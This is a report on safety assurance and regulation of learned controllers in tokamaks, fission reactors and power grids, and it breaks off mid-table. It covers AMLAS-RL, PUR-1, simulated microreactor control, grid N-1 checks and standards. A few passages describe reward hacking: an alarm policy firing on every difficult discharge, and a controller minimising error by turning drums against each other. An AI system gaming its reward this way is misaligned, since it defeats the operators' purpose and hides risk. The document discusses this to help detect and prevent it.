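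AMLAS assumes that a model learns from a fixed set of examples, as most disruption predictors do. A laboratory could instead use reinforcement learning to train the alarm policy, which chooses at each moment whether to wait or fire the pellets. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and call the adapted process AMLAS-RL.

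The third stage changes most because the program generates its own data as it acts. The team therefore writes plans for training, internal testing and verification, and must justify the simulator as it would otherwise justify a data set. In the fourth stage, developers record the reward function and check for reward hacking, in which a program earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. For example, an alarm policy might learn to fire in every difficult discharge if the simulator penalised missed disruptions heavily but barely penalised lost discharges. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. In the last stage, the error log records whole sequences of states and actions. The weakest evidence for the disruption claim would then be the simulated disruptions at high current, which are supported by even less data than the recordings.

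### When a safety case only confirms what its authors believe

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. It appeared to meet all of these requirements in the developers' 1,000 trials. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The vehicle reached its goal in only 57.6% of these trials and spent an average of 23.5 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. This is a good reason to have an independent team try to make the system fail.

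The same example shows how weak evidence can pass as confirmation. The developers measured a success rate of 60.2% against a required 60%, but with 1,000 trials the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 63%. They compared the average time in unsafe zones, 15.9 steps, with a 20-step limit that applies to each mission, so many missions could still have exceeded the limit. The verification team also used a model checker, a program that calculates the probabilities of outcomes in a formal model, but they estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 trials, so this result has statistical uncertainty too. The published formulas also swap the codes for "reached the goal" and "collided", so as written they require collisions in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a slip in the write-up, because the reported results fit the intended meaning, but a proof tool checks a formula as written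 and would not detect the swap.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases, arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe.

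Leveson's remedy is to search for ways the system could be unsafe. Other safety researchers would make that search part of the case. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the reasons why a claim might be false and gain confidence only as they rule them out. For the disruption predictor, the list might include a new kind of disruption at high current, a single cause that disables two sensors, and a threshold that someone adjusted after seeing the test results. Doubts the team cannot remove stay in the case, where a reviewer can see them and estimate their size.

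Laboratories could also check whether past safety cases were right. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A tokamak laboratory could start by recording its predictors' claimed miss rate before each campaign, the confidence in that claim, and the miss rate observed during the campaign. If claims made with 95% confidence held in only seven campaigns out of ten, the laboratory would have good reason to demand stronger evidence before the next campaign.

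## How do the same questions look in fission plants and power grids?

A learned controller in a fission reactor or a power grid often has seconds or minutes to act, compared with milliseconds in a tokamak, so engineers have time to check its commands. But serious failures in these systems are too rare to learn from, and some endanger the public.

### A reactor in Indiana, controlled from Idaho

In July 2026, researchers adjusted the power of a research reactor remotely and automatically in real time for the first time, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). The reactor was PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana. Computers in Idaho calculated how to move an auxiliary control rod, and the link to the reactor ran partly through a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. The University of Illinois was the third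 partner.

The team began with a conventional automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model that ran in a simulation of the reactor's physics. The system kept the power steady and reduced small fluctuations without anyone on site moving the rods by hand. PUR-1's safety systems could override it throughout.

The announcement does not give the power level, the test's length, the communication delay or the size of the fluctuations, and it does not compare the learned model with the conventional loop. The experiment therefore shows that the whole chain worked on a real reactor, but not that the learned model improved control.

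The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Renewed Facility Operating License* for PUR-1 allows at most 12 kilowatts of heat, and normal operation stays at or below 10. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an auxiliary rod that is probably the one the team used. The rod is a sealed plastic container of neutron-absorbing indium foils, and a motor with its own control computer moves it. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands from outside go only to the auxiliary rod, so a remote program cannot move the reactor's three main control rods or change its protection settings.

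The digital twin, a computer model that tracks the reactor using live measurements, updates once a second. In a separate test, sending encrypted data took about 390 milliseconds, which left 610 milliseconds of each second for the calculations. A delay that long would rule out controlling a tokamak's vertical position.

PUR-1 can tolerate the delay because of delayed neutrons. A reactor's power is steady when each generation of neutrons is as large as the last, and reactivity measures how far it is from that balance. In PUR-1, about 0.75% of the neutrons appear late, as fission fragments decay. If a rod suddenly adds reactivity equal to a share r of this delayed fraction, the power jumps by a factor of

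1 / (1 − r)

and then rises more slowly. With r = 0.1, the power would jump from 10 kilowatts to 11.1. It would pass 12 kilowatts within a few seconds if nothing intervened, and eventually grow almost threefold every 80 seconds. A one-second controller would have time for a few corrections before the limit.

The formula no longer holds as r approaches 1, because the chain reaction can then grow without the delayed neutrons. Each neutron generation takes a tenth of a millisecond or less, which is too fast for any remote controller to respond. The best protection is an auxiliary rod too weak to bring r near 1, because that limit holds whatever the software commands.

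### Why PUR-1 is a favourable case

PUR-1 sits in a pool of water about five metres deep and produces about as much heat as six electric kettles. Just after shutdown, a reactor still gives off roughly 7% of its previous heat. For PUR-1 that is less than a kilowatt, which the pool can absorb without pumps. A large power reactor running at 3,000 megawatts would still give off about 200 megawatts and need active cooling.

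Shutdown also has a generous margin, which the licence defines with the most effective control rod stuck in its worst position. The remaining rods must still be able to stop the chain reaction and keep it stopped without further operator action. The reactor therefore has a fallback that does not depend on the learned controller, its data link or its simulator.

That independence matters because the twin is only moderately accurate. Its predictions differed from the measured power by 9.2% on average over two cycles of raising and lowering the power. An error of that size would use up nearly half of the 20% gap between the normal operating level and the licensed maximum. The twin's fast model of where neutrons are in the core differed from measurements by about 18% on average. A controller that adjusts only total power can correct some of these errors using live readings, but one that relied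 on the predicted neutron map could not.

Theos and colleagues report that even the rod's position was hard to measure, because their ultrasonic sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects. They moved the sensor and averaged its readings. Averaging reduces noise but adds delay.

Their anomaly detector shows why false-alarm rates need a time unit here too. In one example setting, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. At one check a second, that would be about three false alarms a minute, so the system can count alarms over time instead of reacting to each one.

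A design from Purdue resembles a predictive safety filter. Chatzidakis (2026) describes a system that uses fixed rules to limit the available actions, forecasts the effect of each remaining action with a neural network, rejects any that would break a safety constraint, and picks the highest-scoring action left. The rules still limit the actions if the network is wrong, but the rejection step catches only the violations that the network predicts.

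### What simulated reactors show about learned control

Microreactors are small enough to transport by truck, and each one earns too little to support a large staff, so their developers have a stronger reason to automate than the owners of large plants. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) simulates a 22-megawatt design controlled by eight rotating drums. One side of each drum absorbs neutrons, so turning that side towards the core lowers the power.

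They trained the learned controllers on a single 200-second sequence of power changes. The reward at each second was

reward = 2 − |actual power − target power|

with both powers in percent of full power. They compared the results with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that responds to an error's size, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The table gives the average error in percent of full power.

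| Simulated test | PID | Learned, one command for all drums | Learned, eight separate commands | Learned, same policy run separately for each drum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp power changes, 200 seconds | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Power reduced to 30%, 200 seconds | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Slow and sharp changes, 20,000 seconds | 0.0064 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 0.19 |

Two of the learned controllers did better than the PID controller in the short tests, partly because only the learned controllers received the drum angle. The angle matters because one degree of rotation has half as much effect at 30 degrees as at 90. Engineers could make a conventional controller adjust for the angle too, which would make the comparison fairer.

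In the long test, the PID controller's average error was about 40 times smaller than that of the learned controller that sent one command to all drums. Over several hours, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up and decays. The PID controller keeps turning the drums until the error disappears, but the learned controllers had never trained on a run long enough for xenon to matter. An average error of 0.26% may be acceptable, but it persisted for long periods, and the reward function did not reveal it.

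Choosing a controller only by its tracking error in the short tests would have meant choosing the most dangerous one. The controller with eight separate commands had the lowest error in both short tests, but it did so by turning some drums against others. In the long test, several drums reached the end of their range and could no longer help control the reactor. The simulator treats the core as a single point, so the effects of opposing drums cancel out. In a real core, opposing drums could overheat one side while the total power stayed on target.

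Running the same policy separately for each drum solved this problem. The drums moved together, and when one was stuck, the others compensated. Tunkle and colleagues also found that learned control handled random noise in the power reading better than PID did, though a real plant would normally filter that noise first. They did not test accidents, for which the design has separate emergency rods.

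Noise caused more trouble in a simulated submarine. Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, studied a cooling loop after its pumps had failed, when only the difference in density between hot and cold water keeps the coolant moving. Shutting down would protect the reactor but could leave the submarine without power. Their controller switched eight heaters, which represented the reactor, on and off as the vessel tilted. It kept the temperature below the limit in tests without added noise. It exceeded the limit when temperature readings were off by more than the 1 kelvin used in training, even though the team had trained it on deliberately unfavourable errors.

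More training data can make a learned controller much more accurate. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to choose control-rod movements to bring a simulated reactor to a requested power. The model came within 1% of the target in 6% of cases when trained on 1,000 examples, and in 92% when trained on 100,000.

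At that scale, none of the 2,000 test runs ended more than 10% from the target. By the rule for failure-free trials, the true rate of such errors could still be about 0.15%, or one in 670. Each run also involved only one decision under normal conditions. Lee and colleagues have not tested the model with broken sensors or abnormal plant states, so they present it as one component in a system with separate verification and monitoring.

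### In US power stations, AI mostly handles documents

US power reactors do not use learned models like these to move their control rods. Lee and colleagues report that the nuclear industry uses machine learning for diagnostics and document processing, but still controls plants with conventional loops designed for each one.

Pacific Gas and Electric announced in 2024 that it would install a generative AI system from Atomic Canyon at its Diablo Canyon plant in California to search the plant's technical documents. Exelon, a US energy company, trained a language model on old incident reports to identify how equipment fails, according to Theos and colleagues.

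These uses are advisory, but they still need testing. If a search tool returns an outdated procedure, for example, a technician may follow it correctly and leave a valve in the wrong position. A plant can reduce this risk by requiring staff to open the controlled copy of a procedure before they use it.

Large US reactors also have little to gain from learned power control, because they usually run near full power for months. Coal plants have more to gain because small adjustments to combustion save fuel. Tunkle and colleagues cite a reinforcement-learning system, trained on past operating records, that engineers deployed in four coal-fired plants to make combustion more efficient.

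### The grid must survive the loss of any one element

Grid operators plan for equipment failures under the N-1 rule, which requires a system with N elements in service to stay within its limits after losing any one of them, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. After a loss, operators adjust the system so that it could survive another.

They check this with a power-flow calculation, which works out how electricity will divide among the lines. In its simplest form, the flow on a line between points i and j is

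flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. The computer finds the angles at which the power entering every point equals the power leaving it. It then removes one element and repeats the calculation.

Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, carry 180 megawatts to a city, 60 each. If one fails, the other two carry 90 each, so the system meets the N-1 rule. Now suppose a learned model recommends disconnecting one line to relieve congestion elsewhere. The other two would carry 90 megawatts each, within their limits, so the recommendation passes a check of the present state. But if one of those lines then failed, the last would have to carry 180 megawatts and would disconnect too, so the recommendation fails the N-1 check.

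Testing the loss of each element in a 10,000-element grid takes 10,000 power-flow calculations, which is manageable, but there are too many possible rearrangements of the grid to test them all. A substation with ten connections and two busbars, the conductors that join them, can be arranged in 512 ways, and two such substations in 262,144. A machine-learning model can help by quickly picking a few promising arrangements, which power-flow calculations can then test. If none passes, operators can keep the present arrangement or change how much the generators produce.

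Software that checks a grid for possible failures needs accurate data. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The regional coordinator's software for this check had been out of effective use for much of the afternoon, partly because it had the wrong status for a power line. A learned model given the same data would also have started with the wrong line status.

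An ordinary power-flow calculation also describes the grid only after it has settled. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power when voltages rose and generators disconnected one after another within seconds. Checking a recommendation against events like that requires simulating how the grid moves from one state to the next, which takes longer and depends on how each generator's controls behave.

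### Competitions, safe learning and a control-room trial

Since 2019, RTE, the French transmission operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Contestants submit a program that manages a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program can switch lines, rearrange substations and change generator output, and it fails if the grid collapses. It can simulate an action's effect before taking it, so many entrants combined learning with a power-flow check.

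*Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021) reports that the winning program in one 2020 competition kept a grid of 36 substations running in every test scenario. A later competition that year attracted more than 300 participants. One of its tracks added an opponent that disconnected lines, and another used a grid of 118 substations. The 2022 winner adapted AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's method for board games. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* reports that rearranging the grid led to a 60% drop in the average need to change generator output.

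Surviving the test scenarios is a weaker requirement than N-1, because a program can survive by luck if the critical line never fails. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023) describes improvements to an earlier entry, mainly an N-1 check that favors arrangements that would survive the loss of a line. The improvements raised the score of a rule-based version by 27%. A reinforcement-learning version performed about as well as the rule-based one but needed much less computing time.

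Some controllers have to act too quickly for a full check of each command. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (2021) describes another approach, which restricts what a controller can learn so that every version provably returns the voltage to its permitted range. In simulations of local grids, the penalty the controller was trained to minimise was more than 30% lower than under a common linear rule. The controller also always stabilised the voltage, which standard reinforcement learning often failed to do. The proof depends on a model of the local grid, so it may not hold if the wiring has changed and the model hasn't been updated.

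State Grid, China's largest grid operator, has installed machine-learning control software in a control room at its Jiangsu company. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (2020) reports that the software exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes and took less than a second to recommend ways to correct voltages and reduce losses. The published results come from calculations on snapshots of the real grid. They are good evidence that the software can handle live data, but they resemble a shadow-mode test more than a trial in which the software's commands changed the grid.

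### How the three settings compare

| | Tokamak | Fission reactor | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Milliseconds for vertical drift, longer for slow changes | Seconds for ordinary power changes, hours for xenon | Often minutes for overloads, seconds or less for voltage and stability |
| Safe fallback | None at full current, and a ramp-down can disrupt | Shutdown, followed by cooling in a large plant | The present arrangement if it is secure, or less power through overloaded lines |
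| Simulator | Detailed ones are too slow, fast ones are approximate | Good for total power, harder for local conditions | Good for settled flows, harder for fast events |
| Recorded failures | Thousands of disruptions, but none at ITER's scale | Many minor faults, very few severe accidents | Many single failures, few large blackouts |

Tokamak designers could copy PUR-1's separate, deliberately weak actuator for slow jobs. For example, a learned controller could adjust the heating power by up to 2% while a conventional system controlled the rest. The learned controller's worst command would then have a limited effect, though even that could matter close to an instability. This approach would not work for vertical control, because the magnets need their full strength to stop a fast drift.

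The grid's method of proposing an action and then checking it is harder to use in a tokamak. A computer can calculate in advance how flows will change if a line fails, but no equally reliable calculation shows whether a plasma will disrupt after a change in heating. Tokamak engineers can use a similar check for narrower questions, such as whether the magnets can still hold the plasma's position.

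Fission and grid engineers cannot train predictors on thousands of real failures, as fusion researchers do. They can train on simulated accidents, but a model cannot learn to recognise a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out. They do have many records of minor faults, such as stuck valves and failed lines, so they can check a model's predictions of these faults against real outcomes. Preventing such faults also removes some of the first steps towards a severe accident.

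## What do regulators and standards require?

Few binding rules for energy plants mention machine learning. Most set requirements based on the function a system performs, so what a plant has to show about a learned model depends on the harm the model's failure could cause. The same disruption predictor could receive almost no official review at one plant and be held to a test it could not pass at another.

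### Grading a function by the harm its failure could cause

IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software. Engineers who use it first estimate how often an accident would happen without the protective function, then decide what frequency is tolerable and require the function to reduce accidents to that level.

Suppose a tank would burst once every 5 years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The protective function may then fail in at most one in 2,000 demands. If the tank also has a relief valve that independently fails once in 100 demands, the function may fail in at most one in 20. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

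| Level | Failures per demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

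The tank's safety function needs SIL 3 without the relief valve but only SIL 1 with it, so adding a simple device can reduce risk more than improving a complicated one.

A disruption predictor belongs in the right-hand column because, if 1% of ITER's discharges disrupt and one discharge starts every half hour, it has to act about once every 50 hours. To meet even SIL 1, it could miss at most one disruption in 2,000, and testers would need about 6,000 disruptions in a row without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. The hourly rates are also better suited to equipment that stays broken until someone repairs it than to a predictor, which can miss one disruption and catch the next.

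IEC 61508 is mainly about harm to people and the environment, but engineers may also use it to protect equipment. Nuclear plants have their own version, IEC 61513, which does not use SILs. A companion standard, IEC 61226, sorts functions into categories A, B and C by their importance to safety. Emergency reactor shutdown is in category A, and its software must follow the strictest rules, in IEC 60880. Even then, British nuclear regulators have long been reluctant to accept a claim of fewer than about one failure in 10,000 demands for a single system that relies on software.

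### Where a trained network fits badly

Software does not wear out, so its failures come from mistakes in its design. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how developers should work at each safety integrity level, in addition to setting a target failure rate. For example, they have to trace every requirement to the code that meets it and analyse the effects of every change.

Traceability is hard to achieve for a trained network because a requirement such as detecting a disruption is spread over all the weights. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line of code that compares a power reading with its limit. Retraining can change every weight, so it is equally hard to confine the analysis of a change to one part of the program.

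The standard also recommends measuring how much of the code the tests run. This works for a program with many branches, because untested branches can hide faults. But a neural network runs nearly the same instructions for every input, so a single test can run all of the code and reveal almost nothing about the network's errors.

A network does better on predictable execution. Once its weights are frozen, it takes about the same time for every calculation and gives the same output for the same input, which not all conventional programs do. But engineers cannot easily predict its output for an input they have not tried, although they can use proofs to answer narrow questions about it.

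The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2 and above. This advice concerns programs that repair faults as they run, so it does not rule out a frozen predictor. An assessor would probably still ask why the advice should not apply.

### Newer documents on AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, helps engineers determine how far existing safety standards apply to AI. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods to fill the gap. No known set of methods is adequate for Class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be in Class I, while a large network that keeps learning during operation would probably be in Class III.

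The report separately grades what the AI does. At usage level A1, the AI can make decisions within a safety function, and at A2 it supports that function without making decisions, for instance by diagnosing faults. Level B covers AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D the design isolates the AI to prevent any such effect. This grading is more useful for a tokamak than a single "AI" label, because moving a model from A1 to D may need only a change in the wiring around it.

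The same standards committee has been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this analysis into requirements. For nuclear plants, IEC TR 63468 (2023) surveys uses of AI in instrumentation and control and considers what future standards should cover.

None of these documents is binding by itself. A technical report contains only information. A technical specification can contain requirements, but like IEC 61508 itself, it is voluntary until a law, licence or contract makes it compulsory. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, found a clear lack of guidance on which method to use for which task and recommended common safety requirements.

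### What nuclear regulators have said

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They say that it is neither a requirement nor guidance, and that one regulator's approval of a use of AI would not commit the others.

They sort uses by two questions: how much a failure could affect safety or security, and how much the AI does without a person.

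| | A person checks the output first | The AI acts with little or no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety | Region 1 | Region 2 |
| Failure could significantly affect safety | Region 3 | Region 4 |

Software that helps design a safety system is in region 3. An AI-optimised protection algorithm is in region 4, where either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage.

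An AI application that looks harmless can still add to the risk. The regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a reactor's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the safety systems have to act more often than their designers intended.

The regulators state that no method currently exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is too strong as a universal claim, because if a predictor, even a neural network, catches enough disruptions without a miss, that record puts an upper limit on its likely miss rate. But the claim is true for most nuclear safety functions, which are needed too rarely to provide enough real test cases. A measured rate can also become obsolete when the plant or the model changes. The regulators conclude that trust may have to come from the surrounding system, such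 as conventional limits on what the AI can output. They also recommend using the simplest technology that can do the job, which may mean not using AI.

The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, ran an exercise in which regulators, plant operators and developers worked through a mock safety case for an AI system that detects anomalies in live reactor data. According to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, they also concluded that explainability alone is not enough where safety implications are high. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that they favoured checking AI output against fixed rules or physics models, and keeping the AI within the conditions it was trained on.

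The participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers. This strictness is justified because an anomaly detector used to justify smaller margins removes some of the protection against its own mistakes, while one that only adds a warning leaves the old margins in place. The case was hypothetical, so the exercise shows what regulators would ask for but did not test whether any real system could provide it.

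The International Atomic Energy Agency has also published advice in *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025), which covers risk assessment, explainability and how regulators can prepare. It favours a graded approach, in which scrutiny increases with risk. The agency notes that the advice does not represent a consensus of its member states. The agency's separate safety standards remain the reference for protecting people.

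### The American search for gaps

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned the most detailed check of existing rules from the Southwest Research Institute. The institute examined more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to meet the regulations. For each guide, it checked whether AI could be used within the guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that, and whether the guide explained how to evaluate the result. It found possible gaps in 71 guides.

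Nuclear Engineering International describes the eight categories of gap. The largest covers periodic testing and monitoring, where guides are written for a person doing the work. Another covers calculations, where guides generally give too little help with judging a learned model's results. The regulations themselves caused fewer problems because they mostly specify what a plant must achieve, not who or what does it. Two exceptions are the regulations on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, which call for physics-based models. The institute also recommended that AI systems detect inputs very different from their training data and stop errors from spreading.

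An NRC working group then considered nine options for filling the gaps (Dennis, 2025, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*). The group preferred various forms of staff guidance, including a single guide on AI for all uses. Its least preferred options included new regulations, reliance on consensus AI standards, and making no changes. Dennis acknowledges that without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

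The NRC does not appear to have filled that gap yet. Its *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, is about the agency's own use of AI. A year later, FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reported that a new strategy was months away and that staff were still evaluating where their approach to licensees' AI might need to change. The NRC's website, updated in November 2026, describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient" and lists no new AI guidance for plants. (Readers searching for such guidance should know that, as the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, an executive order of September 2026 has federal agencies calling AI "super intelligence".)

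### How fusion licensing differs

A US fission power plant needs a reactor licence, and its protection system must meet specific design criteria. These include enough separation from the control system that the protection system still works if the control system fails. The criteria would immediately affect the use of a learned controller, because reviewers would have to establish that it could not prevent a shutdown.

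The Department of Energy oversaw early American fusion experiments. According to the Clean Air Task Force, it regulated the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton as a radiological facility rather than a reactor, partly because the site held at most 5 grams of tritium. For commercial machines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered reactor-style rules, its rules for radioactive materials, and a hybrid of the two. POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines* reports that the commissioners unanimously chose the materials rules in 2023. These rules also cover industrial gauges and irradiators.

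Under the rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in February 2026, the licence would cover possessing, using and producing radioactive material. An applicant would have to describe the machine in general terms, along with its radiation safety procedures, organisation, training, maintenance and inventory. An applicant with a large enough inventory would also have to either show that a release would expose a person off site to no more than 10 millisieverts or prepare an emergency plan. Developers have told the NRC to expect 5 to 10 million curies of tritium at commercial plants, compared with about 40 million at ITER.

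The NRC's draft guidance for applicants, *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*, has headings for shielding, access control, fire, tritium handling, breeding blankets and power failures, but none for plasma control or disruption prediction. The interlocks it describes keep people out of high-radiation areas. Nuclear Engineering International's *Building the fusion energy rulebook* groups thermal shock from a disruption with loss of coolant and chemical hazards, as hazards of large industrial plants, and lists the confinement of radioactive material separately.

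A predictor that protects only the machine may therefore never come before a nuclear safety reviewer. If every disruption could go unmitigated without a significant release, the predictor plays no part in the dose calculation, and its miss rate concerns only the owner. The predictor does matter to that calculation if the applicant assumes that mitigation will keep the vessel intact. The NRC can then examine it by requesting more information or attaching conditions to the licence, but only if someone notices the assumption.

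States will do much of the regulating. Under agreements with the NRC, 40 states regulate about 90% of the country's nuclear materials licences, according to the National Law Review's *Tennessee Establishes First-in-the-Nation State Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026). Tennessee's fusion rule took effect in June 2026, while the NRC was still finalising its own. By September the state had licensed a commercial fusion project by Type One Energy, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy for Bull Run* (2026). The company is developing stellarators, which shape the magnetic field with external coils and largely avoid disruptions because they need no large plasma current. This licence will therefore not show how a regulator treats a disruption predictor.

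Britain also regulates fusion separately from fission. A fission plant needs a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, but the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from that requirement. Instead, the Environment Agency controls their radioactive discharges and waste, and the Health and Safety Executive enforces workplace safety law. Employers must reduce risks to people as far as is reasonably practicable, so a predictor matters to these regulators if the safety of workers or neighbours depends on it.

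ITER is an exception because French law treats it as a nuclear installation, overseen by the country's nuclear regulator. The same predictor could come under a nuclear regulator in France, a workplace regulator in Britain and a state radiation office in Tennessee.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a component qualifies if its failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. Because property is included, a predictor that protects only the machine could fall under the Act but outside nuclear safety review. However, the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. This exemption probably covers a predictor made for ITER, which will not supply electricity, but not one at a commercial plant.

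The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and document its accuracy. If the system keeps learning, the developer also has to limit feedback loops, in which the system's outputs distort its later training data. This rule suits disruption predictors, since their alarms change which disruptions get recorded. The requirement for human oversight suits them less well, because people can oversee a mitigation trigger only between discharges.

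Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk AI for critical infrastructure generally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the compliance deadline to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use, including those in energy supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

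### Grid rules and security guidance

Reliability standards for the US power grid are mandatory, and companies that break them can face large fines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes the standards, and a federal regulator approves them. The standards mostly govern results. For example, transmission operators must assess the state of their system at least every 30 minutes and keep it within its limits, whatever software they use. Certified people must staff the control room. A learned model can recommend switching a line, but the company remains responsible if doing so overloads another line.

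The cybersecurity standards apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A model that switches lines automatically would normally meet that test, so the company would have to authorise and record changes to its software. A planning tool that staff consult a day ahead might not meet it. As with the nuclear regulators' four regions, a change in how people use a model can bring it under stricter rules, even if its code stays the same.

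In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. They advise operators to keep people responsible for safety decisions, plan for the AI's failure, and send data out of the control network without opening a permanent way in. The one-way link at the PUR-1 research reactor sends data out in this way. The agencies also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions. The guidance is voluntary, but an operator who ignored it would struggle to justify that after an incident.

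### Should the rules be lighter or stricter?

The main argument for light rules is that a fusion plant has much less potential to harm the public than a fission plant, and its owner pays for most of the damage from a missed disruption. Designs are also changing quickly. The NRC counts 29 fusion companies in the United States, and their machines differ so much that detailed technical rules would fit few of them.

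Strict rules can also exclude a useful device. A predictor that catches 95% of disruptions makes a tokamak safer than no predictor, even if nobody can show that it meets SIL 1. If the only approved choice were a simpler alarm that caught 80%, there would be four times as many unmitigated disruptions. The three nuclear regulators accept this reasoning in some cases, such as when a robot spares workers a radiation dose.

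Political pressure in the United States is towards lighter rules in general. When the NRC proposed a broad revision of reactor licensing in July 2026, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the revision would remove "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The revision does not concern AI, but the NRC would also have to judge AI applications.

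Supporters of stricter review doubt that the NRC will have the staff for this. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress the agency was losing its most experienced people. Critics of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that reusing other departments' test data would weaken independent review, but the NRC replied that it would still evaluate each project itself. A learned model makes this concern more serious because reviewers have to find problems in data and test procedures that a design drawing would not show.

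Light rules also depend on each owner bearing the consequences of its own mistakes, which may not happen in a fleet. Suppose ten 500-megawatt fusion plants install the same predictor update, and an unusual grid disturbance triggers false alarms at all ten. The grid would lose 5,000 megawatts at once, while grid operators in continental Europe plan for a sudden loss of 3,000. No individual owner would have much reason to test for this.

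A reasonable compromise would be to make every applicant calculate the off-site dose assuming the learned predictor fails. If the dose is acceptable, the nuclear regulator can leave the predictor to the owner and the insurer, and the grid operator can set rules for simultaneous shutdowns. If it is not, the predictor has a safety function and needs full review. The calculation would take an applicant little effort, and it would expose any reliance on the predictor that reviewers might otherwise miss.

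### Classifying one disruption predictor

An imaginary tokamak power station runs 4,000 discharges a year over 2,000 hours. One discharge in 100 would disrupt, or 40 a year. Staff first use a learned predictor for advice between discharges, then connect it to the pellet injectors as a trigger. The trigger's classification depends on whether the vessel can survive a disruption without it.

| | Advice to operators | Trigger, strong vessel | Trigger, vessel relies on it |
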